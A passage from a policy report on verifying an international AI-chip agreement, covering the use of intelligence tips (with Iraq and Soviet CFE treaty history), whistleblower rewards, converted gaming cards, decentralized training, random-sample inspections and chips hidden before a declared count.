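Iraq provides both the best and the worst examples of inspectors using state intelligence. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to declare its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programs and its longer-range missiles. Iraq's declarations that April left out its largest uranium enrichment program, which used electromagnets. An Iraqi defector described the equipment to American officials, and satellite images showed Iraqis moving large objects between sites. On 28 June, IAEA inspectors caught up with a convoy near Fallujah and photographed the magnets on the trucks while Iraqi guards fired warning shots. Iraq admitted to the program on 7 July.

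The inspectors still did not know everything when Hussein Kamel, who had run Iraq's weapons programs, defected to Jordan in August 1995. Iraq expected him to talk and handed over more than half a million pages of documents, which included evidence of a 1990 plan to make a bomb quickly from reactor fuel that was under IAEA safeguards. Kamel also told UN officials that Iraq had destroyed its banned weapons, but governments that cited his defection as proof of Iraq's deceit gave this part of his account much less weight.

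Inspectors returned in November 2002 with more tips from governments that were sure Iraq had rebuilt its programs. The UN commission for chemical, biological and missile inspections, led by Hans Blix, reported carrying out 731 inspections at 411 sites by the time it left in March 2003. The IAEA had carried out 218 at 141 sites by 7 March, when its Director General, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that it had found "no evidence or plausible indication" of a revived nuclear weapons program. Blix later told the BBC that tips from intelligence agencies had led to finds in only three cases, none of them weapons of mass destruction. After the invasion, the American-led Iraq Survey Group searched the country and found no stockpiles either.

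The error arose partly because Iraq had secretly destroyed many of its weapons in 1991 without keeping proper proof. Its accounts did not balance, and governments assumed the missing items were hidden. A country could look equally guilty if its companies scrapped chips without certificates. Tips about that country would then seem more convincing than they should, because they would fit a gap that inspectors already knew about.

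The 1991 tips also differed in kind from many of those in 2002. The defector had described particular machines, which inspectors could photograph. A later claim concerned aluminum tubes that Iraq had certainly tried to buy. American officials thought the tubes were for enrichment centrifuges, while the IAEA concluded from its investigation that they were for rockets. Because the dispute was about the tubes' purpose, finding more of them would not have resolved it.

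### From a tip to a visit

Suppose a foreign government tells the inspectorate that a warehouse near Country X's main port holds 8,000 undeclared H100s. The inspectors should first separate what the source saw from what analysts inferred. When pressed, the foreign government explains that its source, a forklift driver, saw about 1,000 boxes big enough for servers, and that its analysts assumed each held a server with eight chips. The inspectors should also ask when the driver saw the boxes and whether the report has been shared with other governments.

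Next they compare the tip with evidence they can get themselves. If only one in five tips of this kind has turned out to be right, they should start with a probability of 20%. They then discover that the warehouse's insurance cover rose sharply in the month the boxes arrived. If they would expect such a rise in 80% of true cases and 10% of false ones, the probability rises to two-thirds:

*0.2 × 0.8 ÷ (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.67*

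These inputs are judgments, but writing them down forces the inspectors to consider how often an innocent warehouse would look the same.

A request to visit could expose the driver, particularly if only five people have access to the building. It is safest to base the request on the insurance record, which the inspectors could have found without him. They could also hide the warehouse among others chosen at random, but nine decoys and the real target would together use half of the 20 visits a year that the draft by Scher and colleagues allows in any one country. Routine visits to declared storage sites would also provide cover and use up less of that allowance. The provider should approve the wording before the request goes out, since it knows best what might identify its source. The inspected state must then agree to the visit, as South Africa did when the IAEA asked to see Vastrap.

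The inspectors find 1,000 boxes at the warehouse. Of these, 250 hold servers containing a total of 2,000 H100s, all of which Country X had declared as in storage. The other 750 hold network switches and power supplies. The driver had described the boxes accurately, but the analysts had guessed their contents wrongly.

The inspectors should record this result as carefully as a discovery. If a government provides 20 tips and four prove right, a file of only the successes would make it look infallible, when it is right a fifth of the time. The visit clears the warehouse but is only weak evidence about the rest of the country. Country X's declared total stays at 1,000,000 H100e and its expected stock at 1,060,000.

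If the boxes had held 8,000 undeclared H100s, they would have accounted for 8,000 of the 60,000 missing H100e. Adding them to the expected stock as well would have counted them twice, because the estimate of smuggling already allows for chips that nobody has found.

### Why the accused state may object

A government that provides intelligence might exaggerate a tip to embarrass a rival or to get inspectors into a building it wants to know about. It might also keep quiet about an ally. Taking tips from several governments helps only if they have separate sources. Suppose a report of undeclared chips is four times as likely if the chips are there as if they are not, and the inspectors initially put the probability at 10%. One report raises it to about 31%. A second, independent report raises it to 64%, but a second government repeating the same informant should leave it at 31%.

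In February 2003, US Secretary of State Colin Powell told the UN Security Council that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories, citing four sources. The most important was an Iraqi in Germany, code-named Curveball, whose account proved false. American military intelligence had already labeled another of the four a fabricator. Four sources sounded like strong confirmation to people who could not examine them. An inspectorate should therefore ask each provider whether its information came from another service, even if the provider won't name the original source.

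Secrecy also makes it hard for the accused state to defend itself, because it cannot answer a report that it is not allowed to read. For months before the Iraq war, American officials said that Iraq had tried to buy uranium from Niger. The IAEA received the documents behind part of this claim in February 2003, and by 7 March it had concluded, with outside experts, that they were not authentic. The documents were not discredited sooner partly because so few people had been able to check them.

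Inspectors should treat secret intelligence as a reason to look, and base any conclusion on evidence that the accused state can see and dispute. Sometimes the country that supplied the intelligence will agree to release its evidence, as the United States did with satellite images in the IAEA's dispute with North Korea. Otherwise the inspectors need a visit or open records that confirm the tip. If the accused state can veto the visit, as the United States and China could under the draft, an innocent state also loses its best means of clearing itself.

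A state could also plant a source to send inspectors to an innocent site, which would use up one of their visits and make them more reluctant to act on the next tip. Tips about chips are unusually easy to test, because an insider can supply serial numbers. If the vendor's ledger shows that those chips went to a buyer in another country, the source has probably seen something real. If the numbers don't exist, inspectors can find that out in an hour, without using up a visit. A planted source could copy genuine numbers from a declared site, so inspectors should also check them against the declaration.

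Reports from insiders with a grudge need similar care. Friling Law notes that distributors and agents sometimes report violations after disputes over commissions or unpaid invoices. Their motive is a reason to check their claims, but a dealer who was never paid for 500 smuggled chips may well know where they went.

### Protecting and paying whistleblowers

Wasil and colleagues list whistleblowers as a method that doesn't require access to the other state's facilities. Baker and colleagues propose a formal program that the state agrees to, because employees will speak more freely if they meet inspectors regularly. Employers would let staff see, in confidence, some of what the company has claimed. At a data center, inspectors could show technicians the site's entry in the declaration and ask whether it is right. The program could also accept anonymous reports and pay rewards.

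Regular meetings also make whistleblowers harder to identify. If inspectors talk only to people who ask to see them, asking identifies the whistleblower. If they talk to 50 employees every quarter, an employee who reports a hidden data hall does not stand out from the other 49.

Baker and colleagues also recommend interviewing staff who don't intend to report anything, since people lying together may contradict one another. The parties would agree on a narrow list of questions beforehand to protect trade secrets. Better lie detectors would make interviews more reliable, but Baker and colleagues advise against developing them because governments could abuse them. The researchers consider these methods ready to use at short notice, but don't claim to know how well the methods would work against a state that chooses its accomplices carefully.

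The nearest existing model is American. The US Senate's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*, which passed on 20 May 2026, would reward people who report export violations to the Commerce Department. Its main terms are:

- An award of 10% to 30% of any fine the department collects because of the report.
- Eligibility for foreigners, and the option of reporting anonymously until the time comes to claim an award.
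- A decision within 60 days on whether the report is credible, and a formal investigation if it is.
- A ban on retaliation by employers, with reinstatement and double back pay for anyone who wins a case.

Claimants must give their information under penalty of perjury, and the department can bar people who repeatedly send in reports that are not credible. Compliance staff and internal auditors generally can't claim an award for what they learn at work unless they have told the company and waited 120 days, with exceptions such as when the company is obstructing an investigation. An inspectorate might want a shorter wait, because the people who keep the asset registers are the most likely to notice that a declaration omits something.

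The whistleblower bill, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, is not yet law. The Senate passed it unanimously (Office of Senator Mark Warner, *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China*, 2026). A House committee had approved a companion bill 43 to 1 in April (wtfvote.us, *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*), and the Senate's version was still pending in the House in June (whistleblower.law, *The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act Would Close a Critical Whistleblower Gap*, 2026). In early December, congressional leaders agreed to put three other chip bills into the annual defense package. *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* (Eastland) does not list the whistleblower bill among them. One of the three, the Chip Security Act, would require a way to track the location or inventory of advanced chips sent abroad.

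Two existing American whistleblower programs are partly relevant here. In February 2026, the Treasury's financial crimes agency, FinCEN, opened a web page for tips on sanctions violations and money laundering, but said it would pay awards only after finalizing its rules (Mondaq, *FinCEN Launches New Whistleblower Webpage*, 2026). The draft rules, released in April, offer 10% to 30% of penalties above $1 million (Mondaq, *FinCEN Proposes Rule Implementing Treasury Whistleblower Incentives And Anti-Retaliation Protections*, 2026). But IAPS points out that a fine imposed by the Commerce Department's export bureau alone would not qualify. The Justice Department also runs a pilot program, which it widened in 2025 to cover trade and customs fraud (Quinn, *Whistleblowers Welcomed*, 2026).

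Rewards have worked in finance. According to Quinn, a whistleblower program at the US Securities and Exchange Commission has led to more than $6.3 billion in penalties and paid whistleblowers over $2.2 billion. The program has received reports from more than 130 countries, which is encouraging because most chip smuggling happens outside the United States.

The program's weak point is that it pays informants out of fines. IAPS says the export bureau can fine a company up to twice the value of a sale, so a $10 million diversion could earn an informant between $2 million and $6 million. If the seller is a small Malaysian reseller with only $500,000 in assets, the award would be at most $150,000, and the bureau may struggle to collect the money. IAPS acknowledges the problem but still expects the program to be useful, because most big server makers and distributors have a presence in the United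 States.

An inspectorate could not rely on fines to fund rewards for whistleblowers, since a government that is hiding chips is unlikely to pay the people who expose it. The parties would have to fund fixed rewards in advance, perhaps based on how many undeclared chips a report uncovers. Protecting whistleblowers is harder. An American court can order a company to rehire someone, but an engineer in Country X who reports the army's chips needs protection from the state that runs the courts. The agreement would have to let such people leave the country with their families, and another party would have to promise beforehand to take them in.

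## Small, scattered and consumer-grade holdings

Informants are less useful for finding small holdings, because most owners of a few accelerators aren't hiding them. No government has ever asked these owners what they have. They include university departments, start-ups, hospitals that analyze scans, resellers with unsold stock, hobbyists, and gamers whose graphics cards can also run AI models.

These holdings are hard to see from outside. Koopmanschap and Barten report that one of the four data centers Clymer's satellite program missed was a small university cluster. Small holdings can also be hard to find in purchase records. C4ADS traced 56 restricted chips to Chinese universities and institutes, and the chips were in multimillion-dollar contracts for other equipment.

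There are also many places to look. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 10,000 to 30,000 data centers worldwide above 0.1 MW (about 100 H100e). That estimate leaves out server rooms in buildings that aren't considered data centers.

### How gaming cards compare with data-center chips

A gaming card does the same arithmetic as an accelerator, but more slowly and with less memory. The table compares the H100 with the RTX 4090, Nvidia's fastest gaming card from 2022 until early 2025.

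| | RTX 4090 | H100 |
|---|---|---|
| Peak 16-bit operations per second | about 330 trillion | 989 trillion |
| Memory | 24 GB | 80 GB |
| Connection to other cards | about 64 GB a second, through the computer's ordinary slots | 900 GB a second, over a dedicated link |
| Price | $1,599 at its US launch | $25,000–32,000 |

An RTX 4090 is about a third of an H100-equivalent (H100e) and costs less than a fifth as much as an H100 for the same peak speed. Its main drawback is the slow connection between cards. Developers have to split a model that needs more than 24 GB of memory across several cards, and each card then spends time waiting for results from the others.

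Chinese companies have converted consumer gaming cards into AI accelerators. The United States banned exports of the RTX 4090 to China in October 2023, and Data Center Dynamics' *Chinese factories disassemble Nvidia gaming GPUs to make AI accelerators* reports that factories had sprung up to rebuild the cards for data centers. Tom's Hardware's *Single Chinese factory reportedly repurposed over 4,000 Nvidia RTX gaming cards* reports that one factory manager told the Financial Times he had been responsible for taking apart more than 4,000 cards that December. 3DTested's *Desperate Chinese factories repurpose last-gen RTX 3090 GPUs into AI accelerators* describes the same conversion of the RTX 3090, an older card that also has 24 GB of memory.

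The practice continued with the next generation of cards. A video described in TechRadar's *Watch how Chinese are converting thousands of Geforce RTX 5090 cards* shows technicians moving the processor and memory from RTX 5090s to new boards that fit in server racks. According to Wccftech's *A huge inventory of GeForce RTX 5090 are getting turned into AI*, businesses want this card because, unlike the RTX 5090 D, it keeps its full AI capabilities.

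The manager's 4,000 cards come to about 1,300 H100e. A factory that kept up that pace for a year would convert about 16,000 H100e, though December 2023 may have been unusually busy because the ban was new. None of these reports gives a national total.

Converted gaming cards are a problem for the cross-checks in earlier sections. The vendor's ledger lists each one as a gaming card sold to a shop, so a count of data-center chips leaves it out. The rebuilt card has a new board, which may not carry the original serial number.

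### When small holdings matter

The importance of a small site depends on what the agreement forbids. Scher and colleagues estimate that a single site with 1,000 H100e could reach their banned level of 10²⁴ FLOP in 12 days, and one with 100 H100e could do it in 117 days. But two of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared set the ban at 10²⁷ FLOP, which would take the larger site about 32 years.

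Sites too small to train a large model alone can train one together. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes a large company that trains across its own data centers from a community that trains over the internet. Google has already trained Gemini models across its data centers. Training over the internet is harder because home connections are slow. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that training a model with 671 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) in the ordinary way would take 5,000 years over home connections with a typical upload speed of 60 megabits a second.

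Researchers have found two main ways to train a model across scattered computers. In data parallelism, each site holds a complete copy of the model, trains it on different data and periodically combines its changes with the other sites'. Google's researchers found that sites could take up to 500 training steps between exchanges with only a small loss of quality. Sites can also compress what they send. In pipeline parallelism, each computer holds only a few layers of the model and passes its results to the next, so no participant needs enough memory for the whole model.

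Both methods have produced working models. The table estimates the computing each run used as 6 × parameters × tokens, where a token is a word or part of a word in the training text.

| Run | Parameters | Tokens | FLOP | Share of the draft's 10²⁴ limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | 6% |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | 48% |
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10²² | 2.6% |

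*Covenant-72B* (2026) describes what it calls the largest collaborative decentralized training run to date. Participants could join and leave freely, but each needed eight Nvidia B200s, or about 20 H100e. The draft agreement would therefore require every participant to register.

Pluralis-8B is the more worrying result for an inspectorate, because most of its hardware was consumer cards. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes how 330 contributors trained it over 40 days on ordinary internet connections. The network processed 63% as much text as H100s in one place with the same peak computing power would have. Its reported speed implies a pool of only about 40 H100e. At the same efficiency, reaching 10²⁴ FLOP in 40 days would take 4,000 to 5,000 RTX 4090s, about as many as the Chinese factory manager said he took apart in a month. Efficiency would probably fall in a network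 that large.

Epoch AI estimates that the largest training runs over the internet up to the end of 2025 used about a thousandth as much computing as the biggest models. Their computing was growing about 20-fold a year, against fivefold for the biggest models, so they would take more than five years to catch up if both trends held. Epoch doubts that they will catch up this decade, because volunteers are unlikely to gather enough chips. This is reassuring for an agreement that restricts only the biggest models, but much less so for one that limits training to 10²⁴ FLOP, since Covenant-72B was trained over the internet with nearly half of that.

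A state that already has the chips does not have to recruit volunteers to supply them. Scher and Thiergart consider a training run split among 20 sites of 5,000 H100s and argue that a government could easily afford to pay 30% more for it. The overhead could be higher. Epoch cites a test in which going from one site to eight wasted a third of the computing, and extrapolates that 10,000 sites would need six times as much computing as one site. By the same extrapolation, 120 sites would need about 2.5 times as much. If each had 500 H100e, their combined 60,000 H100e would do the work of about 24,000 in one place, which could still reach 10²⁴ FLOP in half a day. A run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly the scale of the biggest models of 2025, would take them about eight months.

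An agreement could try to make such cooperation harder. *The Closing Window* (2026) suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters. If that fails, it suggests lowering the permitted cluster size, though this would make tracking more intrusive. A memory limit should hinder data parallelism, in which every site needs room for the whole model, but it would do less against a pipeline like Pluralis's. *The Closing Window* also proposes asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, but acknowledges that competent adversaries might disguise it.

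### Whether to count gaming cards

The best argument for leaving gaming cards out is that millions of people own them for reasons unrelated to AI. A government could count them only by asking households what is in their computers, and Scher and Thiergart warn that this would raise major privacy problems. They also expect whistleblowers or intelligence agencies to notice any large attempt to pool consumer cards. Koopmanschap and Barten exclude these cards from their analysis and leave the question of whether the cards could be used to break an agreement for further research.

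A complete exemption for consumer GPUs would be easy to abuse. A state could fill a hall with 30,000 converted RTX 4090s, equivalent to about 10,000 H100s, and truthfully declare no accelerators there. It would need no volunteers, so it would avoid most of the risk of exposure that Scher and Thiergart are counting on.

A better rule would go by the size of the collection, not the type of card. The draft by Scher and colleagues comes close, because its definition of an AI chip can include hardware designed for something else that works well for AI. About 48 RTX 4090s in one place would exceed its limit of 16 H100e. Conversion factories and anyone who filled a server room with their products would have to report, but gamers would not. The rule would miss home computers that join a network like Pluralis's. That gap seems acceptable while such networks total tens of H100e, but inspectors should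 revisit it if the networks reach thousands.

### Finding the owners

Scher and colleagues rate how useful each method would be to a government looking for chips in its own country. The ratings are their judgments and do not come from tests.

| Method | 1,000 H100e | 100 H100e | 16 H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory reporting by owners | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful |
| Sales records | Very useful | Somewhat | Somewhat |
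| Inspections | Very useful | Very useful | Somewhat |
| Paying owners to hand in or store chips | Somewhat | Very useful | Very useful |
| Black-market monitoring | Somewhat | Very useful | Very useful |
| Sting operations | No rating | Very useful | Very useful |
| Satellite and aerial images | Somewhat | No rating | No rating |

Owners are more likely to register their chips if they benefit from it. A government could license anyone with more than 16 H100e and allow repair firms and cloud marketplaces to deal only with license holders. Scher and colleagues suggest bundling location tracking with the security updates that owners want for their chips. An owner could refuse the update, so this would work better with individuals and small companies than with a state.

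**Distributors' reports.** Sellers could report every customer who buys more than, say, 1 H100e of chips, the draft's threshold for states to monitor sales. Someone who wanted 48 gaming cards could avoid this by buying two from each of 24 shops, as money launderers split up their deposits. The reports would catch this only if shops also recorded smaller sales and one office added up each buyer's purchases. Scher and colleagues expect that governments could easily obtain records of universities' purchases.

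Some owners will have bought smuggled chips, or failed to pay tax on them, and will stay silent if registering means a fine. An amnesty would let them declare late without penalty. Scher and colleagues also propose compensation. The government could buy the chips, or the owner could keep them in a monitored facility and use them remotely, perhaps with subsidized electricity. The government could also buy broken chips cheaply so that nobody repairs them for use elsewhere.

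If a government pays more for undeclared chips than smugglers charge, people have a reason to smuggle in more and sell them to the government. It should therefore pay only for chips that were in the country before it announced the amnesty. It should also ask applicants who sold them the chips, because one reseller's name may lead to fifty other customers. The amnesty needs a firm closing date, because owners who expect another one next year can wait.

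If an amnesty brings in 10,000 H100e, that total doesn't show how many remain, because the country might have started with 11,000 undeclared or 100,000. Inspectors can learn more by checking how many of those 10,000 already appeared in distributors' reports. If only half did, the reports are probably missing a large share of small owners.

### Checking a random sample

Inspectors can test whether these measures have worked by visiting randomly chosen places that might hold chips. They would first list candidates, such as universities, hospitals, distributors' customers and businesses that use a steady amount of electricity day and night.

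Suppose the list has 20,000 addresses, and inspectors visit 300 of them and find no undeclared chips. If a share *p* of the addresses had some, the chance of missing all of them would be:

*(1 − p)³⁰⁰*

If the share *p* were 1%, the chance that the checks would all miss it would be about 5%. A larger share would be even less likely to escape notice, so inspectors can say with 95% confidence that the share is below about 1%. A shortcut called the rule of three puts this upper limit at about 3 ÷ *n* after *n* checks that find nothing.

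One percent sounds small, but it is up to 200 of the 20,000 addresses. At 500 H100e each, they could hold 100,000 H100e. More visits lower the limit slowly:

| Addresses checked, none with undeclared chips | Upper limit on the share | Addresses | H100e at 500 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 200 | 100,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 60 | 30,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 20 | 10,000 |

These are upper limits, and the true number could well be zero. The limit in H100e also assumes 500 per site. If the same 100,000 H100e were in 20 sites of 5,000 each, those sites would make up only 0.1% of the list, and 300 random visits would miss all of them 74% of the time. Random visits show how common undeclared holdings are, but a few large holdings can contain more H100e than hundreds of small ones.

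The calculation also assumes that inspectors find any undeclared chips at the sites they visit. If they would overlook a hidden server room one time in five, their 300 visits count as only 240, and the limit rises from 1% to 1.25%. Inspectors can't replace an owner who refuses entry with the next name on the list, because people with something to hide are more likely to refuse. A warehouse that isn't on the list can't be chosen at all. A real check would probably also find at least one honest omission, and a single one would by itself raise the limit from 1% to about 1.6%.

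The draft allows foreign inspectors only 20 challenge inspections a year, so the state's own officials would have to make most of the 300 visits. The inspectorate should choose the addresses itself, announce them at short notice and send its staff along on a random sample of the visits.

### Country X's smaller sites

Country X declares 150,000 H100e at 300 smaller sites. Inspectors choose 60 of these sites at random and count the chips. Their counts differ from the declaration by less than 2%, with errors in both directions, so the declared total for the listed sites is probably correct to within about 3,000 H100e.

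The larger risk is sites that aren't on the list. Country X's officials visit 300 of 20,000 candidate addresses, some of them with inspectors, and find no undeclared chips. Assuming 500 H100e per site, the true total for smaller sites could still be as high as 250,000 H100e, two-thirds more than declared.

Country X's declaration is 60,000 H100e short of its expected stock. If those chips were at 120 sites of 500 each, 300 visits would miss them all only 16% of the time, so the clean result makes that explanation a good deal less likely. If they were at 12 sites of 5,000 each, the visits would miss them all 84% of the time, so the clean result is very weak evidence against that explanation.

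Electricity records are a better way to find larger sites. A site with 5,000 H100e in use would normally draw more than 5 MW, and few of the 20,000 candidates would use that much power around the clock. Inspectors should visit every candidate that does, instead of choosing among them at random. Those visits would uncover hidden sites of this size on the grid, but not chips that are switched off and in storage.

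## Chips moved or hidden before the count

A state that wants chips in unpowered storage on the reference date has its best opportunity to move them there after talks open. By then it knows that a count is coming and roughly what the count will cover, but inspectors can't yet visit sites, read asset registers or question shippers.

Some of what a state does in those months is innocent. South Africa took its bombs apart before its safeguards agreement took effect, and its list of nuclear material was still complete. But a state could send 50,000 chips to a friendly neighbor a week before the reference date, declare everything left on its territory, and bring the chips back once the inspectors have finished. Its declaration would match the expected stock, because the expected stock excludes chips that have gone abroad. The Soviet Union did something similar with tanks before a 1990 treaty,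 and other governments spent months arguing about how to respond.

### The Soviet weapons east of the Urals

In January 1989, NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact agreed to negotiate limits on non-nuclear weapons in Europe. On 19 November 1990, 22 states signed the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE). It set equal ceilings for the two alliances, including 20,000 tanks each, and required them to destroy or convert most of the excess. The ceilings applied only between the Atlantic and the Ural Mountains, so a tank in Siberia didn't count. Each state declared the weapons it held in that area on the day of signature.

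| Soviet ground weapons | Tanks | Armored combat vehicles | Artillery | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the treaty area, mid-1988 | 41,580 | 57,800 | 42,400 | 141,780 |
| In the treaty area, November 1990 (corrected declaration) | 21,658 | 31,615 | 15,018 | 68,291 |
| Moved east of the Urals in between | 16,400 | 15,900 | 25,000 | 57,300 |

The figures for weapons moved come from the Soviet government's *Statement of the Representative of the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1991), and the other figures come from a US Senate report in the Federation of American Scientists archive. The moves account for 78% of the fall in Soviet holdings. The Soviet Union said it had also destroyed, exported or converted almost 20,000 weapons, which would more than account for the rest, though it may have done some of this after the treaty was signed.

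The moves were legal and partly public. The Los Angeles Times (1990) reported them eight days before the signing. Moscow pointed out that it had promised in 1988 to cut its forces and had since agreed to leave Eastern Europe. It also said it had too little storage and too few destruction plants west of the Urals. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *The CFE Treaty* (1991) accepts much of this but concludes that the Soviet military also wanted to avoid destroying the weapons. US officials had expected the treaty to eliminate some 100,000 Soviet weapons, but it required the destruction of about 23,000. According to FAS's *Reduction Years*, a chapter from a history of the treaty's inspections, some governments said the moves circumvented the treaty.

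Moving the weapons also reduced the number of inspections the Soviet Union had to accept. The treaty set each country's quota for the first 120 days at 20% of its inspectable units and sites. According to FAS's history of the treaty's early disputes, the Soviet count of these fell from about 1,500 to fewer than 1,000. A count of 1,500 would have required 300 inspections, but a count of 900 required only 180.

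The Soviet Union had also left out 5,457 ground weapons that belonged to naval infantry, coastal defense, rocket and civil defense forces. It had transferred three army divisions to the naval infantry and argued that the treaty didn't cover naval forces. The other 21 signatories rejected this because the treaty covered every weapon in the area that it did not specifically exempt. They refused to ratify the treaty until Moscow gave way.

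Western intelligence agencies struggled to determine whether the rest of the declaration was complete. US officials first told President George H. W. Bush that the declaration was short by 20,000 to 40,000 weapons. Richard Kerr, a senior CIA official, told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in 1991 that American and Soviet figures had roughly matched in mid-1988. He said the agencies had kept track through 1989, but when the withdrawals sped up in 1990, "we essentially lost our place." He thought the Soviet figures described what the army intended to have in the area when the treaty took effect.

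After months of review, the agencies were fairly confident of only about 800 undeclared ground weapons. Roughly 3,000 more had reached the east after signature, so they may still have been in the area on the day of the count. Some observers suggested as many as 18,000, a figure the committee thought nobody would ever be able to confirm. Inspections could not settle the matter because, as FAS's *Inspections and Verification* explains, the right to inspect began only when the treaty took effect. That was in 1992, at least a year and a half after the date of the count.

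The Soviet Union settled both disputes on 14 June 1991. In a legally binding statement, it agreed to cut another 3,738 weapons, the number held by its naval infantry and coastal defense forces. In a separate political pledge, it promised to destroy at least 14,500 of the weapons it had moved and not to store the others in sets ready for military units to use. The promised destruction covered only a quarter of the moved weapons, and NATO could monitor the pledge only by satellite. At a hearing recorded in FAS's *The CFE Treaty*, a senator warned that the pledge might be legally insufficient. The Soviet Union had promised to finish by 1995, but Russia later moved the deadline to 2000, according to FAS's account of the aftermath.

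### The same moves with chips

| Move before the reference date | Trace it leaves | Rule that weakens it |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer abroad | Export filings, the other country's import records, payments for remote use | List all chips sent abroad since talks opened, with the recipient |
| Transfer to the army or an unlisted body | A change of owner in the asset register, falling power use at the old site | Count every chip, whoever holds it |
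| Unpowered storage | A sudden drop in meter readings, freight and warehouse bills | Declare stored chips, and let inspectors visit warehouses |
| False write-offs | A burst of write-offs, no scrap dealer's receipt, later orders for spare parts | Count a chip as working until someone proves its destruction |
| Splitting below the reporting threshold | One large delivery followed by many small transfers | Add up holdings under common control |

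Chips sent abroad are a bigger problem than tanks sent to Siberia. The tanks would have taken months to bring back for an attack on Western Europe, but engineers can use chips in another country over the internet from the day they are installed. The separate schedule of chips held abroad is therefore essential.

A country's ordinary export business can also grow suspiciously fast before a count. The CFE Treaty exempted weapons awaiting export, and within 90 days of signing it, Czechoslovakia had raised its planned exports to about 5,560 weapons and Bulgaria to about 1,326. Other signatories objected. The treaty allowed the exemption only where exports were consistent with a country's normal practice, and a country that reported unusually high numbers in two successive annual reports could have to explain them. Chip inspectors could apply the same test by comparing exports since talks opened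 with those of earlier years, after allowing for growth.

A broad definition doesn't prevent an argument, since the dispute over naval weapons arose even though the treaty's wording favored the other signatories. It would help if each government confirmed in writing, before signing, that the count includes its army, intelligence agencies and state companies. Inspectors could then look for chips that changed hands between these bodies and civilian owners.

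A disposal is harder to prove if inspectors didn't watch it. Kerr testified that some weapons the Soviet Union claimed to have eliminated by the time it signed the treaty were still in the area the treaty covered. An honest operator that scrapped chips before the agreement may also have no certificate. For write-offs made after talks opened, the state should have to produce the scrapped hardware or a dealer's records. Older write-offs deserve more tolerance, because nobody knew then that proof would matter.

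The Senate committee worried less about tanks scattered in small groups, because an army needs complete, trained units to attack. Scattered chips are also less useful than concentrated ones, but the training runs in the previous section show that small sites can work together. Inspectors therefore have less reason to ignore chips that owners split up shortly before the reference date than to ignore scattered tanks.

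### Closing the gap before the count

If the agreement counts chips as of a date before anyone expected talks, later moves don't remove them from the count. The parties to the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) used a past date in a smaller dispute. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania regained their independence in 1991 and stayed outside the treaty, which could have freed the Soviet weapons there from its limits. The parties agreed that Soviet weapons on Baltic territory on or after 19 November 1990 would remain covered, according to the treaty documents on Overheid.nl (1992), a Dutch government website.

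The mid-1988 figures could have served the same purpose for the whole treaty, since both sides roughly agreed on them. But the Soviet Union would then have had to account for more than twice as many weapons, including those it had withdrawn as promised, and might never have signed.

Because chip stocks can grow quickly, a declaration set at a past date could also miss much of a state's current stock. If the stock grew 2.6-fold in a year, a declaration dated one year back would cover only 38% of the state's present chips. Inspectors would have to add everything bought since, and operators would have to reconstruct inventories that many never kept.

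A ban on exporting chips or reassigning them to other bodies, starting when talks open, would directly stop much of the movement before the count. It should not cover new deliveries, because at the recent growth rate a nine-month halt would leave the stock at about half the size it would otherwise have reached. Even this narrower ban would delay cloud companies that move servers for ordinary reasons. Nobody could check compliance before inspectors had access, so a state that obeyed would face these restrictions while a rival might ignore them. States would more readily accept a requirement to give notice of each transfer, which would still create a record that inspectors could test later.

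Chips can go uncounted if states declare them as of different dates. Suppose State A declares its chips as of 30 June and State B as of 31 March. Chips that A ships to B in May appear on neither list. If both declare as of 30 June, the chips belong on B's list, and A's export records show how many to expect. If A reports sending 12,000 and B reports receiving 9,000, inspectors can ask both about the other 3,000. A common date means everyone has to wait for the slowest state, and it doesn't catch chips sent to a country outside the agreement. For example, the states in the Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) treaty all exchanged figures on the same day, but those figures did not cover weapons east of the Urals.

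Securing old records early is the cheapest remedy. The order to preserve records could take effect when talks open instead of at signature. For the CFE treaty on conventional forces in Europe, signature came 22 months after talks opened. Vendors, utilities, shippers and chip owners could also deposit sealed copies of their records with a neutral body. Companies would worry about their trade secrets, and a dishonest government could pressure its own firms, though not foreign vendors, to omit records. Sealed records would let inspectors trace a transfer afterward but would not prevent it.

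A separate protocol to the CFE Treaty made the exchange of data binding at signature, before the treaty took full effect, but left inspections until later. An AI agreement could also require notices of transfers and preservation of records from signature, and preferably allow a few inspections then too. Kerr thought inspection rights would have let the United States track the Soviet moves much more precisely.

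The best approach is probably to secure records when talks open and have all parties declare their chips as of one shared date. The declaration should also list every export, reassignment and write-off since talks opened. This would show recent moves without requiring a full inventory for a past date.

Faster talks would give a state less time to move anything. The Senate committee considered this the only practical alternative in 1990, and Scher and colleagues expect hardware to spread further the longer an AI agreement is delayed. But governments shouldn't insist on agreeing about the numbers before they sign. Earlier talks on forces in Central Europe ended without a treaty after 16 years, largely because the two sides never agreed on how many troops the Warsaw Pact had there.

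### How much could stay hidden

Koopmanschap and Barten expect about a million H100e to remain without a known owner, and they treat that number as an approximate upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. The bound could be too low because a government could also hide chips whose owner is known by ordering the company to move them, and the million doesn't include those chips. It could also be too high because the million H100e are probably spread around the world. At the efficiency of xAI's Colossus 2, a single site with a million H100e would need about 850 MW, making it one of the largest data centers in existence.

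Their range of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e for sites they can't rule out is more useful, although they acknowledge that there is little research on deliberate concealment. How much such a site matters depends on how long it would have to run to break the agreement. The table uses Scher and colleagues' estimate of the time 1,000 H100e would need and assumes that larger sites are equally efficient.

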